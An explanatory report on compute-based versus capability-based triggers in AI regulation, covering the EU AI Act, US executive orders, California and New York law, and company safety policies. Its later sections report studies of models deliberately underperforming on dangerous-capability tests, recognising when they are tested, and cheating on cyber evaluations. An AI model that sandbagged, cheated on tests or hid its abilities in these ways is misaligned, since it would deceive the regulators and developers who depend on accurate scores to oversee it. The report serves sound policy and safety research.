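# Training-compute thresholds as AI regulatory triggers that a model cannot game by underperforming

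## What is a regulatory trigger, and why would sandbagging matter to it?

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making an AI model. Some AI rules set a threshold for it, and a developer that exceeds the threshold on a single model takes on duties that the makers of smaller models do not have, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26. AI companies' own safety policies mostly work differently. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tie stronger security and deployment controls to what a model can do, while regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability.

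A regulatory trigger is the part of a rule that determines which models or companies the rule applies to. A compute trigger imposes duties when training compute exceeds a set amount. A capability trigger imposes them when tests show that a model can do something specified as dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

A trigger determines what a rule covers, but not what it requires. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) breaks the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what threshold to set on that metric, and what to require of the models above it. The metric and the threshold make up the trigger. Two legislatures could agree on a threshold of 10^26 operations while one required a letter to a ministry and the other required outside audits. *Entity-Based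 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) focuses on the trigger and deliberately leaves the duties open. It favors basing the trigger on the company, for example on its yearly research spending, rather than on the model.

A trigger also doesn't have to decide whether a model may go on sale. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets a threshold for online platforms of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company whose platform reaches that threshold must assess the risks its service creates, but the platform isn't banned. The distinction is somewhat less clear in company safety policies, where the same test result can both require extra precautions and delay the release until they are in place.

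User counts and compute totals are both proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike compute triggers but don't object to proxies as such. They argue against naming the dangerous properties in the law instead, because nobody yet agrees on what those properties are or how to measure them, and finding out is a large part of the point of regulating now. A trigger that requires proof of danger comes too late to help with that.

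### What the operation count measures

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs examples through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each pass takes a great many additions and multiplications, which computer scientists call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* likens it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus.

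The total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this mistake when they describe a Californian bill's limit as operations per second, although the bill counted total operations. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. It would take more in practice, because chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed.

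The case for counting operations rests on the observation that, for more than a decade, models got better as developers used more compute to train them. More compute lets developers use more parameters, which can hold finer patterns, and more data from which to learn those patterns. Researchers who compared training runs of different sizes found that a model's prediction error, or "loss", fell fairly regularly as compute rose. They call such regularities scaling laws. These laws describe past models and may not hold for future ones.

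Loss is also only an indirect measure of danger. A model can get slightly better at predicting the next word of a chemistry text without anyone knowing what new things it can do. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still think it is the best available basis for an initial assessment.

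The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models is still growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it runs, for example to reason at greater length before answering. A count of training operations excludes inference compute.

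### What a test score measures

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. It may be a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, or red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model more freely. High scores on a well-made test are fairly easy to interpret, because a model that writes a working attack on a piece of software has shown that it can. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a failure shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. Heim and Koessler expect a potentially large number of false negatives for this reason, and they note that slight changes in a prompt's wording can change the results substantially.

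Testers try to close the gap by elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples of such work: adjusting the computing time a model gets during the test, fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task), and wrapping it in scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The Code calls for methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

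That second demand is about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as models strategically underperforming during evaluations. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* classes it as deception and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Such a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is, or may be, under test. A tester can use the idea of sandbagging without a theory of whether software has intentions. In practice, it is enough that the model can do better than it scored and that the shortfall appears because of the test or its consequences.

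A low score can come about in several ways, and a regulator would have to respond to each of them differently.

The model may lower its own score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experiments in which models scored below their usual level when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. A capability trigger creates the same situation because a high score brings regulatory duties. An honest developer could then unknowingly report a false result to the regulator, so penalties for lying would not solve the problem.

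The developer may also arrange the low score. A company could train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, a technique known as password-locking. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses password-locked models as an admittedly imperfect stand-in for models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. A company could also use cruder methods, such as choosing only tests the model is likely to fail or instructing it to answer wrongly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the experiment that gave sandbagging its name in AI research relied on instructions of this sort. Because people plan this kind of underperformance, audits and fines can target them.

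A model sometimes scores below its true capability because the testers ran short of time, wrote a weak prompt or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. This is honest under-elicitation, not sandbagging, though the two may produce the same score. Better testing fixes under-elicitation. It is harder to say whether it also fixes deliberate underperformance, because the model is then working against the measurement.

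### Input, output and two ways of being wrong

Suppose a rule applies to any model that correctly answers at least 60 out of 100 virology questions. A model that could answer 75 can avoid the rule by answering only 45, without anyone forging a document. If the rule instead applies to any model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the model can't avoid it by underperforming. The developer's chips have already performed those operations by the time there is a finished model to test, and the model's answers can't change the total.

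Compute triggers appeal to people worried about sandbagging mainly because a model cannot lower its training compute by underperforming. Training compute is an input that people record about the training run, whereas a test score depends on what the model outputs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* likewise lists technical inputs and capability metrics as separate elements that a definition might contain. Developers can also estimate training compute while planning the run, before there is a model to test. People can still evade the trigger by misreporting the figure or designing a model to stay under the threshold.

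A trigger that a model cannot game by underperforming is useful only if it catches the right models. Any trigger can err by missing a dangerous model or by capturing a harmless one. Sandbagging only lowers scores, so it makes a capability trigger miss more dangerous models but can hardly make it capture more harmless ones. A compute trigger makes both errors even without deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer OpenAI's o3-mini as a likely example of a missed model, because it matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding and they doubt that training it took anything like 10^26 operations. A compute trigger also captures large models that turn out to be harmless. Raising the threshold reduces these needless captures but misses more dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse.

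The harm from each error depends on the duties the trigger imposes. A needless capture makes a company do some testing and paperwork, and it takes up the time of regulators who, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, are already short of technical expertise. A missed model causes no visible harm until something goes wrong, and until then nobody has a legal reason to examine it. If crossing the threshold leads only to notification and tests, needless captures are a fairly small burden and the threshold can be low. Requiring expensive safeguards would make that burden larger. Heim and Koessler conclude, as a rule of thumb, that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and more provisional duties.

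### Three thresholds with three jobs

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same thinking when it distinguishes between compute, capability and risk thresholds. It defines a threshold as a value, fixed in advance, above which extra safety measures become necessary. The triggers described above use compute and capability thresholds. A risk threshold more directly limits how likely a given harm may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

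Regulators ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Today's estimates are unreliable because there is little historical data on AI disasters and a huge number of ways one could happen. Capabilities are easier to assess, but risk also depends on other factors, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared society is. Compute is the easiest to measure but the least directly related to harm.

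Koessler and her colleagues therefore give each type of threshold its own function and say that none can substitute for another. Compute should be an initial filter that picks out models for scrutiny, oversight and a few precautions such as better security. It should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for further safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions if risk estimates were good enough. Until then, they should help companies set their capability thresholds.

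Later work mostly agrees, at least about compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as a cheap first screen and should not be used alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a useful pre-screen but objects that it does not govern what happens after training.

This division of labour is sensible, but it only half answers the worry about sandbagging. A model cannot escape a compute filter by underperforming, but it can still underperform on the capability tests that come next, which decide what safeguards the developer needs under this scheme. Triggering on compute gives regulators a first step that no model can influence through its answers, at the expense of a close connection between the trigger and the danger. Regulators have to weigh that benefit against the dangerous models the filter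 will miss because their training used too little compute to reach the threshold.

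## Which rules are triggered by compute, and which by measured capability?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to identify the AI models they regulate most heavily. The US federal government did the same from 2023 to 2025. The voluntary scheme it set up in 2026 identifies models by testing them, as the companies' own policies mostly do. Some legal texts don't clearly separate compute from capability, most of all in the EU, where the compute figure is formally only evidence of capability.

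### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models in two layers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) must also manage the dangers those models pose.

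The Act sets no numerical threshold for the outer layer, but the European Commission, which enforces these rules, set one in guidelines. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This threshold is low, since about 53 A100 chips running at their rated speed could do that much computation in ten weeks. The Commission calls it indicative and allows exceptions in both directions, so a model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech might not count as general-purpose, while a model below it that handles a wide range of tasks might. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

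Article 51 formally classifies models as posing systemic risk based on capability. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the provider proves otherwise. The provider's own operation count is enough to trigger it, and the Commission doesn't have to test the model first.

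The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Since developers can estimate total training compute while planning a run, the Commission may learn of a model before it can be tested.

Article 55 sets out the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardized protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license can be exempt from some of the ordinary duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

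Compute also determines when someone who modifies another company's model takes on duties of their own. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission set the threshold high to spare small developers. As a result, someone could use a small amount of compute to teach a model a dangerous skill without becoming a provider under this rule.

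These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, started on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, so some older systemic-risk models are still in a grace period.

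The European Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology makes that necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. In April 2026 the Commission still gave the threshold as 10^25.

### The first American compute trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about its plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes it as applying primarily to the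 government. The reporting duty was one of the few parts that applied to private companies.

The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its main one, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. None of its successors kept this second threshold. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and one could in principle help design a pathogen despite being trained with a tiny fraction of a chatbot's compute. The lower threshold was a sensible correction to a crude rule, but such corrections are limited, because the people who wrote this one had to guess in advance which subject would be dangerous at small scale.

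Both figures were provisional, since the order left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal compute trigger after less than fifteen months. The new administration also canceled the requirement to share safety test results with the government, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

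### California and New York

California revived the 10^26 threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to teach it to reason, the model exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage would exceed it alone.

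In the EU, exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption about a model's capability, whereas in California, exceeding 10^26 FLOP makes the model a frontier model, and the developer has no procedure for arguing that it is too weak to count.

Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and controls catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor this sort of company-based trigger, although they suggest looking at research spending. The difference could be important because a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing could train a model of any size and still have only the first two duties.

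From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, because the compute threshold is in the statute.

New York adopted almost the same rule after amending its first version. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, that version required a frontier model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December but complained, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with lawmakers, and she signed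 the amended version on 27 March 2026.

The final Act covers the same models as California's law. Dropping the cost condition makes the trigger more durable, because falling chip prices would have let more and more training runs escape the original bill. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $60 million, for example, would not have been covered. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with a test of revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Training compute therefore still determines which models New York covers, but no longer which companies have the heaviest duties.

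Those duties include implementing, publishing and following a framework for managing risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a Californian company can't avoid it by having no office there. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, gets broad powers to write and enforce rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million. The original version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

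The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no obligations under it yet. AP reports that Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI regulation, but such an order can't repeal a state statute, and New York completed its amendments three months later.

### The federal framework of June 2026

The current US federal scheme uses measured capability, not training compute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains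 no compute figure, revenue figure or score.

A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

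The criterion is performance on secret tests of hacking ability, measured against a secret threshold. Little else about it is public. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined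 to produce the key ones anyway.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and would exempt lower-cost software. If so, officials use some filter to choose which products to test, though the order doesn't mention one. That filter could be price, the developer's reputation or even training compute.

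Of the government rules described here, this one is the most exposed to sandbagging. Keeping the benchmark secret gives some protection, since a developer can't easily train a model to fail questions the developer has never seen, but it helps less against a model that recognizes a hacking exercise as a test. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. And because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered, even if it performed as well as it could.

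The scheme may be less voluntary than the order's text suggests. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points to two events that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. Conner works for a think tank that is hostile to the administration, but these events support the argument fairly well. They happened before the framework existed, so no threshold set by the framework could have triggered the government's intervention.

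### What the companies' own thresholds measure

Company safety policies are older than most of these laws, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers mainly borrowed the practice of having companies write down in advance how they will identify and handle severe risks, but they did not adopt the policies' trigger.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3, which include automatic filters on what the model reads and writes, special access rules for trusted users,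 and security against theft of the model.

The policy sets no fixed score as a trigger, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Staff assemble the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Unlike a fixed score, this process lets people take into account a suspicion that a model is underperforming, but it also leaves outsiders unable to say with confidence whether the trigger should have fired.

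Two of the thresholds rest partly on facts other than test results. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It applies to systems that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, are heavily relied on, and have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model that hides its skills in a test does not change how many of the company's systems it can access. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own standard, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

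A model reaches the other threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times more compute and three times better algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, two years' progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To hide the speedup, a model would have to hold back in its everyday work as well as in tests, which would make it much less useful.

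The consequences of crossing a threshold have become less certain. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. It does promise to delay in some situations, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

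Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI can rate a model's capability as High or Critical in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented ones. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes the threshold for High in self-improvement in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model meets it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant. A High rating in any area requires security controls. In the first two areas, it also requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers the model to the public. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI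 had not worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities.

That gap became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called this evidence preliminary and said it had made work on safeguards at every stage of training more urgent.

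The phrase "cannot rule out" matters because a model that underperforms can escape a rule that applies only when tests prove a dangerous capability. If a company instead acts whenever tests fail to rule the capability out, a low score is not enough, because the testers must also believe it. Anthropic (2026) moved in the same direction in February. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Neither company has bound itself to treat all uncertain results this way, though, and each decides for itself when it is uncertain. OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for further research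 and is still developing evaluations for it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, since someone has to estimate the expected harm. DeepMind also runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching a level.

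The EU's Code of Practice turns this company habit into something closer to a legal standard. Companies that sign the Code must define "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Companies then set out which safeguards each tier requires. Because the companies write the tiers rather than the Commission, two companies can put the same capability in different tiers. A provider comes under these rules because of its training compute, but what it must then do depends largely on measured capability.

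### How the triggers apply to one model

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the company offers it in Europe, the presumption of systemic risk applies and the company must notify the Commission. California's law doesn't apply, because the run used only half the required compute, and New York's won't either when it takes effect. If further training brings the total to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the company becomes a frontier developer in California, but its revenue is too low for the heavier duties. The NSA could designate either version, but only if the company hands the model over and the NSA's tests bring out the skill.

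| Instrument | Trigger | Value | What it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Compute and type of output | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Compute, as a rebuttable presumption of capability; or designation | 10^25 FLOP (unchanged as of April 2026) | Notification within two weeks, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
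| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers | Set by each company | Safeguards for each tier | Voluntary way to show compliance |
| Executive Order 14110 | Compute | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | Compute | 10^26 operations | Quarterly reports | Proposed September 2024; not final when the order was revoked |
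| California SB 53 | Compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations including later training; $500 million a year | Transparency and incident reports; published risk framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute, then revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million a year | Disclosures and incident reports; published risk framework for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
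| Executive Order 14409 framework | Classified tests of cyber capability | Secret; set by the NSA director | Up to 30 days' early government access | Finalized August 2026; voluntary and unpublished |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability, partly usage and pace of progress | Described in words | Safeguards and analysis in Risk Reports | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability | High and Critical levels | Security controls and safeguards | Version 2, April 2025; OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026 |
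| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Capability | Critical capability levels | Security and deployment safeguards | Version of September 2025 |

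## Do models underperform on purpose, and can testers tell?

A capability trigger depends on a model's test score. That score equals the model's true capability minus any capability the testers' prompts and tools failed to elicit, and any the model deliberately withheld and the testers didn't recover.

Suppose again that a rule applies to any model that answers at least 60 of 100 questions correctly, this time in biology. With ideal prompting and full cooperation, a model would answer 72 correctly. A slightly clumsy prompt lowers its score by 4, and it misses another 20 on purpose, which leaves it at 48. If the testers then work harder and recover 10 of those 20, the score rises to 58, but the rule still doesn't apply because they needed to recover at least 12. Recovering half of the hidden ability might be a respectable research result, but here it helps the regulator no more than a failed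 attempt would.

The further a model's ability is above the line, the more it has to hide. A model capable of 98 would have to miss another 39 questions, which would look odd if it did well at everything else, while a model capable of 62 would have to miss only three more. Chance moves the score on a 100-question test by about five points in either direction, so testers couldn't detect a three-point shortfall from that score alone. With 2,000 questions, chance moves the score by only about one point, so small shortfalls are easier to detect if testers know what the model should have scored.

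*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from refusal on safety grounds. A refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does, but testers can usually see it, and they can avoid it by testing a version of the model without safety training.

Models can also score too high by cheating, which can make a harmless model look dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Regulators can't count on cheating to cancel out sandbagging, and if they see only the final score, they can't tell how much either one affected it.

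### Underperformance with and without instructions

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could, on instruction, do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, summarises the finding as showing that either the model or the people handling it could shape the scores arbitrarily. Selective underperformance arouses less suspicion than failing every test, because a model that is excellent at chemistry homework and poor on nerve agents could pass for one whose developer had removed the dangerous knowledge.

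That experiment showed that models can underperform on purpose, but not whether they would do so unasked. Later in 2024, Meinke and colleagues tested models that had a reason to score low but no instruction to do so. Some of the models underperformed when high scores had unwelcome consequences. The experimenters had made the incentive easy to find, so a regulator can't use the result to estimate how often models sandbag in ordinary testing.

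*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's underperformance depends on whether it believes a high score has consequences. The researchers prompted Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, to hide its ability, so this experiment also concerns what a model can do on instruction. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note explaining that the task was a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and that testers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it.

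In about half of the labelled attempts, the model's written reasoning expressed doubt that the label was genuine, and in those attempts the model nearly always answered honestly. When the reasoning treated the label as genuine, the model nearly always underperformed. The researchers then trained Kimi on invented documents that made the label credible. The doubts almost disappeared, and underperformance rose to 96% on labelled questions but stayed at zero on unlabelled ones.

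A real capability trigger would make the label true. Laws, company policies and commentary on them are public, and later models will probably have much of this text in their training data. Those models may learn from it, without any invented documents, that a high score on a virology test brings restrictions. Kimi had a prompt telling it to act on that information, so it is unclear whether later models would do so unprompted.

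Haroen and colleagues offer mildly reassuring evidence on whether models fake good behaviour under observation without being prompted to. Before using prompts, they tested 13 open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 20 billion to about a trillion parameters, in staged situations where the model faced a threat such as decommissioning and could avert it by misbehaving. None faked good behaviour. Most either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved despite knowing that they were being tested. However, these tests measured conduct, and a model that doesn't fake good behaviour might still deliberately lower its score on a capability test. The survey also left out the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are the strongest available.

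For closed models, outsiders depend mostly on what the developers publish. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document issued with the model) described a fairly light check, in which an AI grader looked for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this check relies on the model stating in its visible reasoning that it means to hide something. By his account, Anthropic claims only that a sandbagging model might often keep quiet about it, but probably not every time.

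The strength of that argument depends on how often such a model would give itself away. If it underperformed in 100 of the sampled transcripts and gave itself away in 5% of those, the chance that none of them would reveal it would be 0.95^100, about 0.6%. If it gave itself away only once in a thousand times, the chance would be about 90%. Nobody knows which rate is closer for a model that is really trying to hide it, and Mowshowitz expects the habit of thinking out loud to fail just when it matters.

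Anthropic returned to the subject in August with its *Risk Report* (2026). A central claim of the report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means skill at doing things without overseers noticing. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Anthropic's suggested reasons why a model might underperform on purpose include improving its chances of deployment and being monitored less, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

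### Do models know when they are under test?

A model that can't tell a test from ordinary use would have to hide its ability everywhere, and its customers would notice. Sandbagging by the model's own choice therefore depends heavily on evaluation awareness. (Sandbagging that a developer arranges does not, because the developer knows perfectly well when the test is.)

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and about working with a lot of autonomy. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on 2 December 2026 that a pre-release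 version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

Those two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that awareness more than tripled. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's post, does report that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. The researchers have tracked these properties since May 2026, and some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

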